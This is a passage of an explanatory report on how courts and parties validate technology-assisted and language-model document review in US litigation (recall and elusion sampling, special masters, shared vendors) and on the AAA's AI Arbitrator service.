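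Some later agreements give the number more weight. In their *Joint Progress Report* (2026), the parties to an antitrust case against the healthcare company Zelis and several insurers ask the court to approve a version with samples of 400, 400 and 1,200. This version repeats the warning but makes a review that reaches 70% presumptively valid. The insurer Cigna and its opponents went further in a proposed *Stipulated Order Regarding Use of Technology Assisted Review* (2025), which makes 75% presumptively reasonable and requires the requesting party to prove otherwise. They took the protocol from another lawsuit against Cigna and agreed that one validation sample could serve both cases. A fixed threshold reduces argument, but a review with a true recall slightly below it can score above it by chance, and Cigna's opponents would then have to show what was wrong.

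Because the samples are small, chance can skew the estimates. In the rich collection, 50 responsive documents out of 2,000 suggest an elusion rate of 2.5%, but the true rate could easily be from 1.9% to 3.3%. That uncertainty alone means recall could be between about 74% and 82%. In the sparse collection, the same calculation puts recall between about 37% and 58%. The Broiler order doesn't require the parties to state such a range, though the Cigna agreement requires one for the number of responsive documents in the software's pile.

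A random sample is also a poor way to find one particular document. If the engineer's warning is among the 800,000 documents that the software discarded, a sample of 2,000 has one chance in 400 of including it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no cleverer design avoids this, because the necessary sample grows in proportion to the size of the pile divided by the number of misses to be ruled out. To be 95% confident that the software missed fewer than 1,000 responsive documents, the lawyer would have to read about 2,400 discarded ones and find none responsive. Ruling out 100 misses would take about 24,000. Grossman and Cormack therefore advise lawyers to run targeted searches of the discarded pile as well, for the kinds of document that the review was most likely to miss.

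### What the Cerebras terms guarantee

The Cerebras protocol calls for a different test, which samples the documents that the AI rejected. The sample must have a 95% confidence level and a margin of error of plus or minus 2%. According to eDiscovery Today, the elusion rate (the share of rejected documents that are in fact relevant) is expected to be no more than 3%.

The confidence level and the margin of error determine the size of the sample. The usual formula for the number of documents is 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ margin², where 1.96 is the factor for 95% confidence and 0.25 allows for the worst case, in which half the documents are responsive. A margin of 2% requires about 2,400 documents, and a margin of 5% requires only 385. The larger sample is worth having because it gives a more precise estimate. If about 3% of the sampled documents are responsive, the true elusion rate is probably between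 2.4% and 3.8% with the larger sample, but between about 1.4% and 5% with the smaller one.

The 2% margin applies to elusion, not recall, and Grossman and Cormack say lawyers often get this wrong. They compare it to a survey of how many Canadians believe the earth is flat. If the answer is 2%, or 760,000 people, a margin of 2% of all Canadians is as large as the answer. In the sparse collection, one percentage point of elusion is 9,800 documents, more than the review found in total.

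The 3% ceiling is strict in some collections and very lenient in others. If the AI's reject pile in the rich collection had an elusion rate of exactly 3%, it would contain 24,000 responsive documents, and recall would be about 76%. In the sparse collection, the pile would contain 29,400 responsive documents, and recall would be about 23%. In any collection with a richness below 3%, the AI would pass even if it rejected every document.

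The protocol entitles the lawyers for the authors suing Cerebras to the document counts from the AI's first run. They can multiply the elusion rate by the number of rejected documents to estimate how many responsive documents the AI missed, then compare that estimate with the number of responsive documents they receive. They can also point to an earlier ruling by Judge Illman, who signed the protocol. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), the plaintiffs wanted samples of about 3,400 documents, enough for 98% confidence with a 2% margin of error, while OpenAI proposed 95% confidence with a 5% margin. They also disagreed about whether to measure recall or elusion. According to the law firm Sidley, Illman let each party choose its own confidence figures but required it to disclose them, along with its end-to-end recall, which covers the whole process.

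### Which documents belong in the sample

A producing party can improve its score by leaving one of the piles out of the test. The main dispute over validation in a group of lawsuits was about such an omission. The lawsuits claim that drug makers and pharmacy benefit managers (companies that run drug coverage for insurers) inflated the price of insulin. One defendant, Express Scripts, proposed to sample its rejected documents, except those that had gone through its quality-control review. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports that Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh sided with the plaintiffs and ordered the Broiler method, with samples from all the documents subject to TAR. Exterro's *Court Clarifies Flexibility and Transparency in TAR Protocol Disputes* quotes Singh's concern that Express Scripts' plan could lead to "opaque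 and potentially unreliable recall calculations".

Suppose, for example, that the pump maker's reviewers were careless with the rich collection, and 125 of the 500 sampled documents that they had rejected were responsive, instead of 25. They would have wrongly rejected about 25,000 documents, and recall would be 67%. If the pump maker left the documents its reviewers rejected out of the calculation, it could report 82%.

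Singh agreed with Express Scripts on other points. He accepted the company's stated aim of at least 70% recall without making the figure binding. The plaintiffs also wanted to know which pile each missed document came from, which the Broiler order requires parties to disclose. Singh considered the request premature because the review hadn't started. The Zelis parties have also agreed to withhold this information. Each side will learn roughly how many responsive documents the other's reviewers and software missed, but not whether a particular document was missed by the reviewers or the software. A party that receives a damaging email from the sample won't know whether to ask for better software training or a second human review.

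In an antitrust case brought by peanut farmers, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia merged the two rejected piles into one. Under its *Validation Protocol Order* (2020), the lawyer labels 300 documents from the responsive pile and a second sample from everything else. The parties choose the size of the second sample so that the margin of error for recall is no more than 3 percentage points. This avoids the confusion in the Cerebras terms because the margin applies to recall, the number the requesting party cares about.

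Precise recall figures need very large samples, but the order caps the second sample at 2,500 documents. The rich collection would need more than 4,000, so the cap would leave a margin of error of about 4 points. The sparse collection would need more than 25,000, and its margin would be about 10 points. Requesting parties would benefit most from a precise figure in sparse collections, where elusion is least informative, but those collections also need the largest samples. Merging the piles also makes it harder to tell whether people or software caused the errors.

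The Broiler and peanut orders both leave out documents that keyword searches removed before the review began, on the assumption that the parties have already settled that step. Suppose the pump maker's search terms had first removed another million documents, 1% of them responsive. The review would have missed another 10,000 responsive documents, and its end-to-end recall would be 72% instead of 78%. Grossman and Cormack added the documents removed by keywords as a fourth pile in their own later version of the protocol. They recommend sampling 1,600 of them. If none of the sample is responsive, the lawyer can be 95% confident that no more than 0.23% of the pile is.

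They use the Biomet litigation as a warning. The keyword search there found only about 60% of the relevant documents, so the whole review must have found well below 60%. The judge nevertheless concluded that the process had missed "a comparatively modest number of documents".

### Measurements of language models

The same test works for a language model, since the lawyer who labels the sample doesn't need to know how the software selected documents. In 2026 Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave compared Relativity aiR, the tool that LinkedIn used, with an older TAR process from the same vendor. They used 45,004 documents from a public archive of the opioid litigation. An expert labelled a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 responsive documents. The language model had picked 64 of them (88% recall), and the older process had picked 47 (64%).

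The model had higher recall than the older process but lower precision. In the expert's view, 29% of the documents it picked were responsive, compared with 39% for the older process. Precision had been 85% in the earlier trial of aiR, so a good result in one case is weak evidence about the next. Low precision hurts both sides, because the requesting party has to read many irrelevant documents and the producing party hands over documents it could have kept.

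The ranges are also wide because the sample contained few responsive documents. The model's true recall could be anywhere from 78% to 94%, and the older process's from 52% to 75%.

Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed Redgrave's data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* and concluded that the comparison was unfair. In the older process, junior contract lawyers read what the software selected and made the final decisions, while nobody filtered the language model's choices. When the contract lawyers' decisions are applied to both, recall is 64% for the older process and 59.5% for the model. Without those decisions, recall is 97% and 88% respectively.

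This shows that much of the apparent gap came from the contract lawyers, but it doesn't show that the older software is better. The 97% figure counts everything the older software put forward for human review, which was about three-quarters of the collection. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that using it this way would probably cost too much. They also have a stake in the comparison, since they hold a patent on another method they tested. That method learned from 2,000 of the contract lawyers' labels and did about as well as the language model. The study covers only one famous case, so the results may not carry over to a dispute that nobody has written about. Redgrave has kept its prompts confidential, which makes the test hard for others to repeat.

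The Redgrave sample is also a real example of a weak elusion ceiling. The older process did not pick about 880 of the 1,000 sampled documents, and 26 of those were responsive. Its elusion rate was just under 3%, low enough to satisfy the Cerebras terms, even though it had missed more than a third of the responsive documents.

### Who labels the sample

In the Broiler protocol and its later versions, the sample is labelled by the producing party's lawyer, who may have worked on the original review. The requesting party receives the missed documents that this lawyer now recognises as responsive, but not the documents labelled non-responsive a second time. Under the Broiler order, the table lists those documents only by identification number and label.

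Suppose the pump maker's reviewers wrongly treated every maintenance report as non-responsive, and the lawyer who labels the sample makes the same mistake. In the rich collection, the lawyer might recognise only 10 of the 50 responsive documents in the software's sample and 5 of the 25 in the reviewers' sample. The estimated number of missed documents would fall from 25,000 to 5,000, and estimated recall would rise from 78% to 95%. The bottler would see an excellent score and 15 missed documents, none of them a maintenance report.

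Blind labelling stops the lawyer from being stricter with the discarded documents than with the others, but it doesn't prevent or reveal a narrow rule applied to every document. Grossman and Cormack say that a recall estimate is meaningless unless the labels behind it are independent of the review. In their example, a party takes a sound set of labels and changes 30% of the responsive ones to non-responsive. Its recall looks adequate at 70% when measured against the original labels, but is at most 49% when measured against an independent expert's labels.

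If the bottler labelled the sample instead, it would certainly find mistakes, but many might be honest disagreements. In the Redgrave test, the contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the contract lawyers accepted. Of all the documents that either accepted, both accepted only 32%. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier studies in which pairs of professional reviewers agreed on between 16% and 35%. When one senior archivist labelled the same records twice, the two sets of labels agreed on between 60% and 81%. Cormack and Grossman conclude that disagreement doesn't make either review unreasonable.

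Grossman and Cormack propose a way to separate honest disagreement from a bad review. Two independent teams would label the same sample, and one team's labels would serve as the standard. If the original review matched that standard as well as the second team did, the producing party could say its review was as good as a competent human team's. As of 2021, they knew of nobody who had tried this. It would double the cost of labelling, and it would help the bottler only if the pump maker didn't give both teams the same narrow instructions.

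A court has let the requesting party do the labelling at least once, after the ordinary process failed. In a case against the pharmacy chain Walgreens, the plaintiffs had to search their own documents, and they used TAR. In August 2022 they said their production was substantially complete, with fewer than 18,000 documents, although some of them had produced about 140,000 in a similar case against another chain, CVS. Walgreens noticed that documents from the CVS case were missing, and the plaintiffs admitted that their software had scored those documents below the cut-off. They produced over 280,000 more and again said they had finished.

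eDiscovery Today's *Deficient Productions Due to Flawed TAR Approach Leads to Sanctions* (2026) describes what happened next. The court appointed Grossman as special master, and her tests raised "serious questions" about the production. Under a plan that the court approved, Walgreens read samples of the plaintiffs' documents, labelled them, and retrained the plaintiffs' software with its own labels. It found more than 77,000 additional responsive documents. Judge Virginia Kendall later found that the plaintiffs had narrowed their definition of responsive partway through the review without explanation, made simple mathematical errors and failed to read more than 500,000 documents that they had excluded from TAR.

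Walgreens had an obvious interest in calling documents responsive, and the plaintiffs complained that it could control the outcome without any checks. But Walgreens had to apply the plaintiffs' own definitions, and the plaintiffs had helped draft the plan. Kendall rejected their complaint and ordered them to pay what Walgreens had spent on its motion to compel.

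## What can a neutral expert or a shared operator add?

In the Walgreens case, the court did not have to rely on either side's account of how well the software had worked, because Grossman, who worked for neither side, ran her own tests. A neutral can also look at material that one side refuses to show the other. The pump maker won't let the bottler's lawyers read its prompt or browse its rejected emails, but it might show both to an outsider who has no stake in the case and will tell the bottler only whether the review is sound.

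A neutral third party can advise, decide or operate. An adviser examines the system and reports on it, and the judge or the parties choose what to do about the report. A decider settles disputes about the system, such as whether the pump maker may stop searching. An operator stores the documents and runs the software for both sides. An adviser may be enough if the parties disagree only because one of them lacks information. If they would still disagree even if both had it, they need somebody who can decide. An operator mainly helps a party that fears tampering or false reports about what the software did.

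### Who appoints a neutral, and who pays

US federal judges can appoint an expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The judge may ask both sides for nominations and can choose anyone willing to serve, whether or not the two sides agree on that person. The expert must report any findings to both sides, and either side can then question the expert under oath before or during the trial. In most civil cases the parties pay the expert, in shares that the judge sets. They can still hire their own experts, so two companies may end up paying for three.

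Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge appoint a special master to manage or decide part of a case. For pretrial disputes, either the parties must consent or the matter must be one that no available judge could handle effectively and in time. The judge must hear the parties before appointing anyone, and they can suggest candidates. Candidates must disclose any connection that would disqualify a judge, such as a financial interest in one of the parties.

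The parties usually pay for the master too. When dividing the bill, the judge considers how much is at stake, what each side can afford, and whether one side did more to make a master necessary. A producing party that refuses every reasonable request therefore risks paying most of the fees.

A party normally has 21 days to object to a master's decision. The judge usually considers the master's findings of fact and conclusions of law afresh, but overturns a procedural ruling only for abuse of discretion. Many disputes about how to sample documents or when to stop reviewing them are likely to count as procedural, so a master's rulings on them may be hard to overturn.

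### What Grossman could decide in the broiler chicken case

The broiler chicken order gave Grossman a part in the process well before the final validation test. By 19 January 2018, a producing party that wanted to use TAR had to name its software and vendor. It also had to describe in general terms how it would train the software, which kinds of documents it would leave out, and how it would check quality. The requesting party then had seven days to raise concerns. It could also suggest example training documents, though the producing party could refuse them.

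If the two sides couldn't agree about any of this, or about recall and validation, they had to go to Grossman. Under the terms Gilbert approved, they would follow her direction unless someone showed good cause not to. Either side could also ask for her help with disputed search terms, or with sample sizes that seemed too burdensome. Both sides could still ask the court to review any of her decisions or guidance, including her decision on whether a document review was complete.

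The order also made the parties do some work before they involved her. A producing party that objected to a search term had eight days to support the objection with information, such as estimates of how many relevant and irrelevant documents the term would add. A special master who has those estimates can settle the matter quickly, without first having to ask for information to support a claim that the term is "too broad."

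The order did not, however, require the producing party to send Grossman the sampled documents that its lawyer had labelled non-responsive. Like the requesting party, she had no routine way to notice if the lawyer's labelling rule was too narrow.

A judge could fix this in the pump maker's case by having the special master read 200 of the documents labelled non-responsive, which would take four hours at 50 documents an hour. The bottler would learn whether the labels were sound without seeing the pump maker's irrelevant documents.

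### Two experts and a retired judge

When each side hires its own expert, a judge may have to choose between two technical proposals. This happened in an antitrust case about diisocyanates, chemicals used to make polyurethane foam. The plaintiffs claimed that manufacturers had conspired to cut supply and raise prices. Five of the defendants, including BASF and Dow, had collected more than 10 million documents in total and wanted the court to approve their plan for searching them. The plaintiffs wanted it to impose a different one. Grossman was the plaintiffs' expert this time, and Daniel Regard was the defendants'.

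The court appointed James Francis, a retired federal magistrate judge, as special master. He heard technical presentations from both experts and, after mediation failed, wrote a recommendation for the judge in which he found fault with both plans (*In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation*, Francis, 2021).

| Issue | Defendants' plan | Plaintiffs' plan | Francis's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to stop the review | At an estimated recall of 70% | When the last two batches are at most 5–10% responsive and contain nothing new or important | Examine the last batches, but set no rigid limit |
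| Documents removed by search terms | Leave them out of the recall figure | Sample them | Recall must take them into account |
| Mistakes by human reviewers | Leave them out of the recall figure | Sample the rejected documents | A court shouldn't force the defendants to count them |
| Share of documents that the search terms retrieve | 29–55%, depending on the company | 67–87% | The defendants hadn't shown that their terms were reasonable, but other terms than the plaintiffs' might be |

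Francis relied on an example from Grossman to explain why the search terms mattered. Suppose the terms keep 70% of the responsive documents and the software then finds 70% of those. The defendants would report 70% recall, although the whole process found only 49% of the responsive documents.

He also faulted the defendants for ignoring evidence that their own software would produce. They planned to use continuous active learning, which keeps putting the most promising unread documents at the front of the queue, so the share of responsive documents falls from batch to batch. The reviewers should continue if the responsive documents in the last batches include important evidence, but if they are all routine invoices, the next batch is unlikely to contain anything better.

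This check is attractive to opponents because it doesn't expose any irrelevant documents. Under the plaintiffs' plan, each defendant would have had to say which of the responsive documents came from its last two batches. The plaintiffs were entitled to those documents anyway, apart from privileged ones, so they would have learned something about the unread documents while the defendants revealed almost nothing more that was confidential. The check wouldn't help if the reviewers had trained the software to rank a whole category of responsive documents at the bottom, because that category would never reach the last batches.

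Francis's technical knowledge also helped him with the search terms. The defendants complained that the plaintiffs' terms would make them review every document about lunch prices or meeting minutes. He replied that they had misunderstood their own process, since the software would soon rank such documents near the bottom, so people probably wouldn't read them. The defendants also wanted the phrase "in person" to count only in documents that named a competitor. Francis pointed out that an employee might write about an in-person meeting with "Joe" without naming Joe's company.

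Nevertheless, he recommended that the judge deny both sides' requests. A producing party may choose its own method if the method is reasonable, and he thought the defendants could still come up with one. He also thought the plaintiffs' plan went beyond what the law required, partly because it counted human reviewers' mistakes. Courts had generally not insisted on counting these, and a responsible producing party would monitor its reviewers throughout. He suggested that a court could allow for such mistakes by expecting a recall of perhaps 72% or 75% instead of 70%.

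That allowance is too small if the reviewers are careless. In the earlier example of careless reviewers, the pump maker could report a recall of 82% when the true figure was 67%. Raising the target by five points wouldn't have exposed the problem. Francis was addressing only whether the court should compel these defendants to count the errors before anyone had shown that their reviewers were careless.

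Like Francis, many neutrals make recommendations and leave the decision to a judge. In antitrust litigation over generic drug prices, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania adopted a document protocol in 2019 that a special master for electronic discovery had recommended, and nobody filed an objection. In *McConnell Dowell v Santam* (2016), an Australian insurance dispute with about 1.4 million documents to review, the Supreme Court of Victoria appointed a special referee to report on how to manage discovery, and the parties agreed to use TAR.

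### Actos: labelling the documents together

Opponents can also share the system itself. In the Actos litigation, both sides took part in training it. The plaintiffs' committee and the drug's maker, Takeda, agreed on a protocol for searching Takeda's documents and presented it to the court, according to Quimbee's *In re Actos Products Liability Litigation*. Judge Rebecca Doherty issued it as an order in July 2012.

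eDiscovery Daily's *Louisiana Order Dictates That the Parties Cooperate on Technology Assisted Review* describes the steps. The two sides would choose four important employees, whose email would supply the first sample. Three experts would then train the software to score every document for relevance, with both sides collaborating. Afterwards there would be random quality checks, and Takeda could still read documents for relevance, confidentiality and privilege. Peck's opinion in *Rio Tinto* adds that experts from each side would review and label the seed set simultaneously.

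The plaintiffs' experts would therefore take part in labelling decisions as they were made, instead of inspecting a sample of them later. Suppose the bottler and the pump maker did the same. When a maintenance report about a leak came up, the pump maker's expert might call it routine and the bottler's expert might call it central to the case. They would argue about that one document before the software had learned anything from it. If the bottler discovered the same disagreement only after the review, the pump maker might have to search a million documents again.

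In return, Takeda had to let its opponents' experts read emails that turned out to be irrelevant. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *MDL 2299 Court Orders* lists a nondisclosure and confidentiality agreement attached to the protocol. The agreement reduces the risk of giving the experts this access, but they would still remember what they had read. The plaintiffs gave something up too, because their experts' labels would show Takeda what they considered important.

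Takeda also made the final decision on individual documents, since its lawyers could reject a document as irrelevant even if the jointly trained software had ranked it highly. Joint training protects the requesting party from a biased ranking, but that party still needs a sample of the documents the lawyers rejected afterwards. The court had appointed special masters three months earlier, but the sides' own experts would label the documents, so the arrangement depended more on cooperation between opponents than on a neutral party.

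### EORHB: one vendor for both sides

In *EORHB v. HOA Holdings*, a dispute arising from the sale of the Hooters restaurant chain, Judge Laster wanted the parties to share a vendor rather than the work of labelling documents. According to the transcript quoted by Electronic Discovery Law, the vendor would have to keep each side from seeing the other's documents. If the parties couldn't agree on a vendor, he would pick one from names they sent him. He gave reasons of efficiency, saying that claims of this kind can involve a huge number of documents and that he wanted to avoid "burning lots of hours with people reviewing." His remarks did not specify who would train the software.

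In May 2013, the court changed the order to let the plaintiffs go back to traditional review, because they expected to produce so few relevant documents that predictive coding, another name for TAR, would probably cost them more than it was worth. The court also dropped the requirement to share a vendor. On that change, the order quoted by Electronic Discovery Law records only that the parties had agreed they didn't need to use the same platform. It adds that the changes would not prejudice anyone. The defendants kept the vendor they had proposed, Kroll Ontrack, and its review software.

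The case is poor evidence about whether shared operators work, because nothing in the order suggests that the parties had tried one. It does show that a judge who imposes a shared operator may find that neither side wants it. The parties decided that they could do without the efficiency Laster had offered.

The bottler might have a stronger reason than cost to want a shared vendor. A vendor that worked for both sides could draw random samples like the one in the Uber case, so the bottler wouldn't have to rely on the pump maker to draw them honestly. The vendor could also keep its own record of which prompt ran on which documents, so the bottler would no longer depend on the pump maker's account.

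But the vendor would use whatever labels or prompt the pump maker's lawyers supplied, so the review could be badly designed even if the vendor ran it honestly and without error. The vendor would also hold both companies' secrets in one place, which makes a leak more damaging. And it might favour the party more likely to hire it again, probably the company with a million documents. The two sides could reduce that last risk by splitting the vendor's fees and both receiving its logs.

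### A neutral reader for prompts

Neutral experts are useful in a new way when a language model does the review, because the most informative document about the review is then the prompt, which the producing party wants to keep secret. In the LinkedIn case, a special master could have read the prompt and the error figures that the plaintiffs were refused, and reported only whether either suggested a problem. This would have given the plaintiffs some evidence about the review without their first having to find a specific deficiency in it.

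LinkedIn might still have objected that this was discovery about discovery, and that it would pay for part of it. But its secrecy objection would have been weak. Under the rule in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a company should be able to show its prompt to a neutral bound to secrecy without losing work-product protection, though it would be wise to include this in the appointment order.

A neutral could also test the prompt with emails written by the other side. The bottler's lawyers might write 40 imaginary emails like those they hope to find, such as an engineer's complaint phrased as a joke or a warning buried in a maintenance report. The neutral would run them through the pump maker's prompt and report how many the model accepted. The pump maker wouldn't see the emails, which reveal the bottler's theory of the case, and the bottler wouldn't see the prompt. If the model rejected all the warnings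 in maintenance reports, the neutral could ask the pump maker's lawyers to explain or correct the prompt. The result would depend on how closely the imaginary emails resembled real ones, so the test could supplement but not replace a random sample of the actual documents.

### Cost and delay

Special masters can be expensive, especially in cases that last for years. In the Actos litigation, the court appointed its first special masters in April 2012, issued separate orders on a master's and a deputy's fees that autumn, and appointed a master and two deputies in May 2014. They handled much more than software, including lawyers' requests to attend hearings by telephone. Parties with billions of dollars at stake can afford this, but in a small case a special master might cost more than the software dispute is worth.

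Judges can control the cost by giving the neutral a narrow task. If the bottler worries only about the rejected documents, a neutral who reads 300 of them and writes two pages will cost much less than one who supervises the whole review. The cost of a narrow task is also easier to divide fairly, because the judge can make the bottler pay if the labels are sound and the pump maker pay if they aren't.

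Delay is harder to avoid. The diisocyanates plaintiffs filed their supporting papers in late March 2021, the parties argued the motions on 2 August, and Francis reported three weeks later. After about five months, the defendants still needed a new plan and the judge had yet to rule on Francis's recommendation. A busy judge without Francis's background might have taken just as long and explained the technical problems less well. But the parties could have saved some of that time by asking Francis to draft a protocol as well as assess the two they had written.

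### Choosing someone both sides will accept

Few people have the experience for this work, and those who do tend to have published opinions about it. Grossman has worked as a special master and as one side's expert, has written much of the research that lawyers cite about TAR, and holds a patent on one method. Grossman's CV (2021) lists an order she issued in *Rio Tinto*, where the court described her as one of the most knowledgeable lawyers about TAR, if not the most.

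Parties who choose a neutral are partly choosing a method, though none of this shows that Grossman favours plaintiffs or defendants. The plaintiffs' plan in the diisocyanates case repeated wording from the broiler chicken order she had signed as special master, including the rule that a recall figure doesn't settle the matter by itself. Both sides in the broiler chicken case had to count mistakes by human reviewers. Francis, the neutral in the diisocyanates case, thought requiring this of the defendants would go too far. A producing party with careless reviewers would have done better with Francis, whatever either neutral thought of the parties.

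A conflict-of-interest check won't reveal this kind of difference, because it covers connections to the parties, not settled views about sampling. The bottler and the pump maker should ask candidates how they would measure recall, and read their earlier orders and testimony. They should also choose before the review begins, when neither company knows which approach will suit it. Under Laster's method, the judge chooses only if the parties fail to agree. This gives each side a reason to propose somebody moderate, since the judge is unlikely to pick an obvious partisan.

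Opponents may also come to accept a neutral through experience. In *Managing Multidistrict Litigation in Products Liability Cases*, a guide for federal judges, Rothstein and Borden (2011) observe that parties often come to trust a judge's fairness as the judge learns the case, and may then agree to let that judge hold a trial that the law would otherwise send elsewhere. A special master could earn the same kind of acceptance by ruling against each side a few times with clear reasons, but a neutral who appears only once, to approve a finished review, has no chance to do so.

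Two companies can also hire a neutral by contract, without a judge, and agree to accept the neutral's findings. This works as long as both cooperate, but if the pump maker refuses to hand over documents the neutral asks for, the bottler has to go to court to enforce the contract. In the broiler chicken case, a party that ignored Grossman would already have been disobeying a court order.

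## Will both sides accept a decision drafted by an AI?

A special master usually rules on how two companies search their documents, while an arbitrator is a private person the parties agree to let decide the dispute itself, instead of a court. US courts will normally enforce the arbitrator's decision, called an award, even if the arbitrator made an ordinary mistake about the facts or the law. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit that runs such cases, launched the AI Arbitrator, a service in which software drafts the award and a human arbitrator reviews and signs it. According to Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025), no major arbitral institution had offered this before. At first the service took only two-party construction disputes in which both sides were willing to argue on documents alone, so nobody had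 to judge whether a witness was telling the truth.

### From filing to award

Suppose the pump maker also laid the pipework in the bottler's new hall. It finished three weeks late, and the bottler has withheld the last $40,000 of the price. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the case would go like this:

1. The pump maker files its claim online, agrees to the process and pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and the arbitrator's pay. The bottler has ten business days to agree as well. If it refuses, the pump maker gets its money back, and the case goes to ordinary AAA arbitration if the contract provides for that.
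2. The pump maker submits its arguments and evidence, the bottler answers, and the pump maker may reply. Each step has a deadline of ten business days. The software and the arbitrator may consider only what is in these submissions.
3. The software summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal authorities, and both companies check the summaries and comment on them.
4. The software picks one human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. Either company can object on grounds such as bias.
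5. The software drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and must normally sign within five business days of the deadline for the companies' comments.

According to the American Arbitration Association's web page *AI Arbitrator*, the human arbitrator also reviews the software's work before it drafts an award. The software lists the key issues for the arbitrator to edit, then analyses each one for the arbitrator to comment on. The parties never see that analysis or the draft award. Once the award is issued, the arbitrator can correct a typing or calculation error but can't reconsider the decision.

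Checking the summaries lets the companies catch misreadings. If the software overlooks the bottler's letter complaining about the delay, the bottler can say so. But the software might summarise that letter correctly, along with the pump maker's excuse about a late steel delivery, and then give the excuse too much weight. Neither company would see that mistake. The AAA has a plausible reason to keep the draft private, because a pump maker that had seen a draft for $40,000 would fight a final award of $15,000. Keeping it private also means that neither company can tell whether the arbitrator changed anything.

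### Training, testing and cases so far

According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. Construction lawyers and arbitrators from the AAA's panel gave feedback throughout testing, and QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, helped build the system. Feiner reported in *All rise for JudgeGPT*, for The Verge, that the underlying models come from OpenAI. The AAA's announcement includes no figure for how often the drafts matched human arbitrators' decisions.

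Brauer (2026), in *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution*, asks which awards the AAA used and who won them. Suppose contractors won 70% of the 1,500 cases because they mostly filed when an owner plainly owed them money. A system that learned to expect contractors to win would be unfair to the bottler when the evidence was evenly balanced. A TAR seed set can cause a similar bias, but its labels come from one of the opponents, whereas the AAA chose all the material for this system. The AAA could publish the win rates without revealing any individual award.

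The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises cost savings of 35–45% and time savings of 20–25% compared with its traditional documents-only arbitration. These are its own figures, which its *2025 Annual Report* attributes to "early testing". According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, the AAA has also said that a case could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a cut of 40–50% and about twice the advertised time saving. Under the rules, if both companies use all their time, the deadlines add up to 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting the days for commenting on the summaries. A case can therefore take 45 days only if the parties file early or the AAA starts counting later.

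Few parties have used the service. *The surprising case for AI judges*, a February 2026 interview in The Verge with the AAA's then president, reported one case on its docket. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the system had not issued its first award as of March, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. By comparison, businesses filed 11,983 cases against each other with the AAA in 2025, though many of those would not have qualified. The service was still limited to construction in May 2026. The AAA has since opened it to commercial disputes, again with two parties and documents only, although there was very little public record of its use in construction.

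### What tests of other models suggest

No outside group appears to have published a test of the AI Arbitrator's accuracy or even-handedness, so the closest evidence comes from other systems. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 an experiment that judges had already taken, including 61 US federal judges. Participants decided which state's law governed a hypothetical car accident. The experiment varied where the accident happened, whether the legal doctrine was a firm rule or a looser standard, and which party seemed more sympathetic. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, significantly more often than the human judges.

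Opponents should find this encouraging, because a party gained nothing from being sympathetic. But every case in the experiment was designed to have a correct answer, and the pipework dispute may not have one if the contract is vague about who bears the risk of late steel.

Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment that gave the same 99 disputes between consumers and a platform to two successive versions of Anthropic's model Claude. The versions agreed on 88. Of the other 11, ten changed from a win for the consumer to a win for the platform and one changed the other way, which raised the platform's win rate from 86% to 95%. If each change had been equally likely to favor either side, a split this lopsided would occur only about once in 85 tries. The newer version was stricter about requiring claimants to prove their case from the documents.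 That may be the better reading of the law, but a consumer and a platform would still disagree about which version should decide their case.

Under the AAA's rules, the version of the rules in force on the day of filing applies to the case. The rules don't specify which version of the software applies, although the AAA's web page already lists notes for release 1.6. The Cerebras protocol requires more openness about model changes, but it covers only the sorting of documents.

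### What the parties are relying on

The bottler and the pump maker have little basis for relying on the model itself, since they can't test it or see its draft. In *The AAA AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) directs their attention to the human arbitrator, arguing that human judgment "gives the process legitimacy" and that the arbitrator remains responsible for the award. The AAA's rules describe the AI's role in stronger terms than its publicity does. Parties who sign up consent to have the AI make "a preliminary decision", while the web page says the AI does not make case decisions on its own.

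The more carefully the arbitrator reviews the AI's draft, the more protection the review provides. Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, questions how freely a reviewer can decide after reading a finished draft. The process also costs a third less, and because the arbitrator's time is probably a large part of the cost of a small case without hearings, the arbitrator probably does less work. To find out whether the draft sways its arbitrators, the AAA could have a second arbitrator decide some of the cases without seeing it, a blind check like the one in the Broiler protocol. It could also publish how often arbitrators reverse the draft's result.

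Without such figures, the parties are mostly relying on the AAA. It chose the training material, its software selects the reviewer, and its own governance committee oversees the system. Under the rules, the parties can't hold the AAA or the arbitrator liable, or call either to testify. Arbitrators commonly have such protection, but here it also means that if a company suspects its arbitrator signed the draft without reading it, it has almost no way to find out.

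The AAA does have a reputation to lose, and contractors can go elsewhere if they think its awards are poor. The bottler has one dispute and will see only one award, but a large builder with dozens of disputes could notice a pattern. Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator* suggests that such companies may run pilots and track the time, the fees, the quality of the awards and later challenges to them.

Defenders reply that nobody has to take part, a point Svetlana Gitman of the AAA makes in Mayer Brown's account. This is a real safeguard, because a company that distrusts the AI Arbitrator can use a human one, a choice the plaintiffs in the LinkedIn case didn't have with LinkedIn's software. Companies can also agree at the start that the award will be only advisory, which lets them try the system at little risk.

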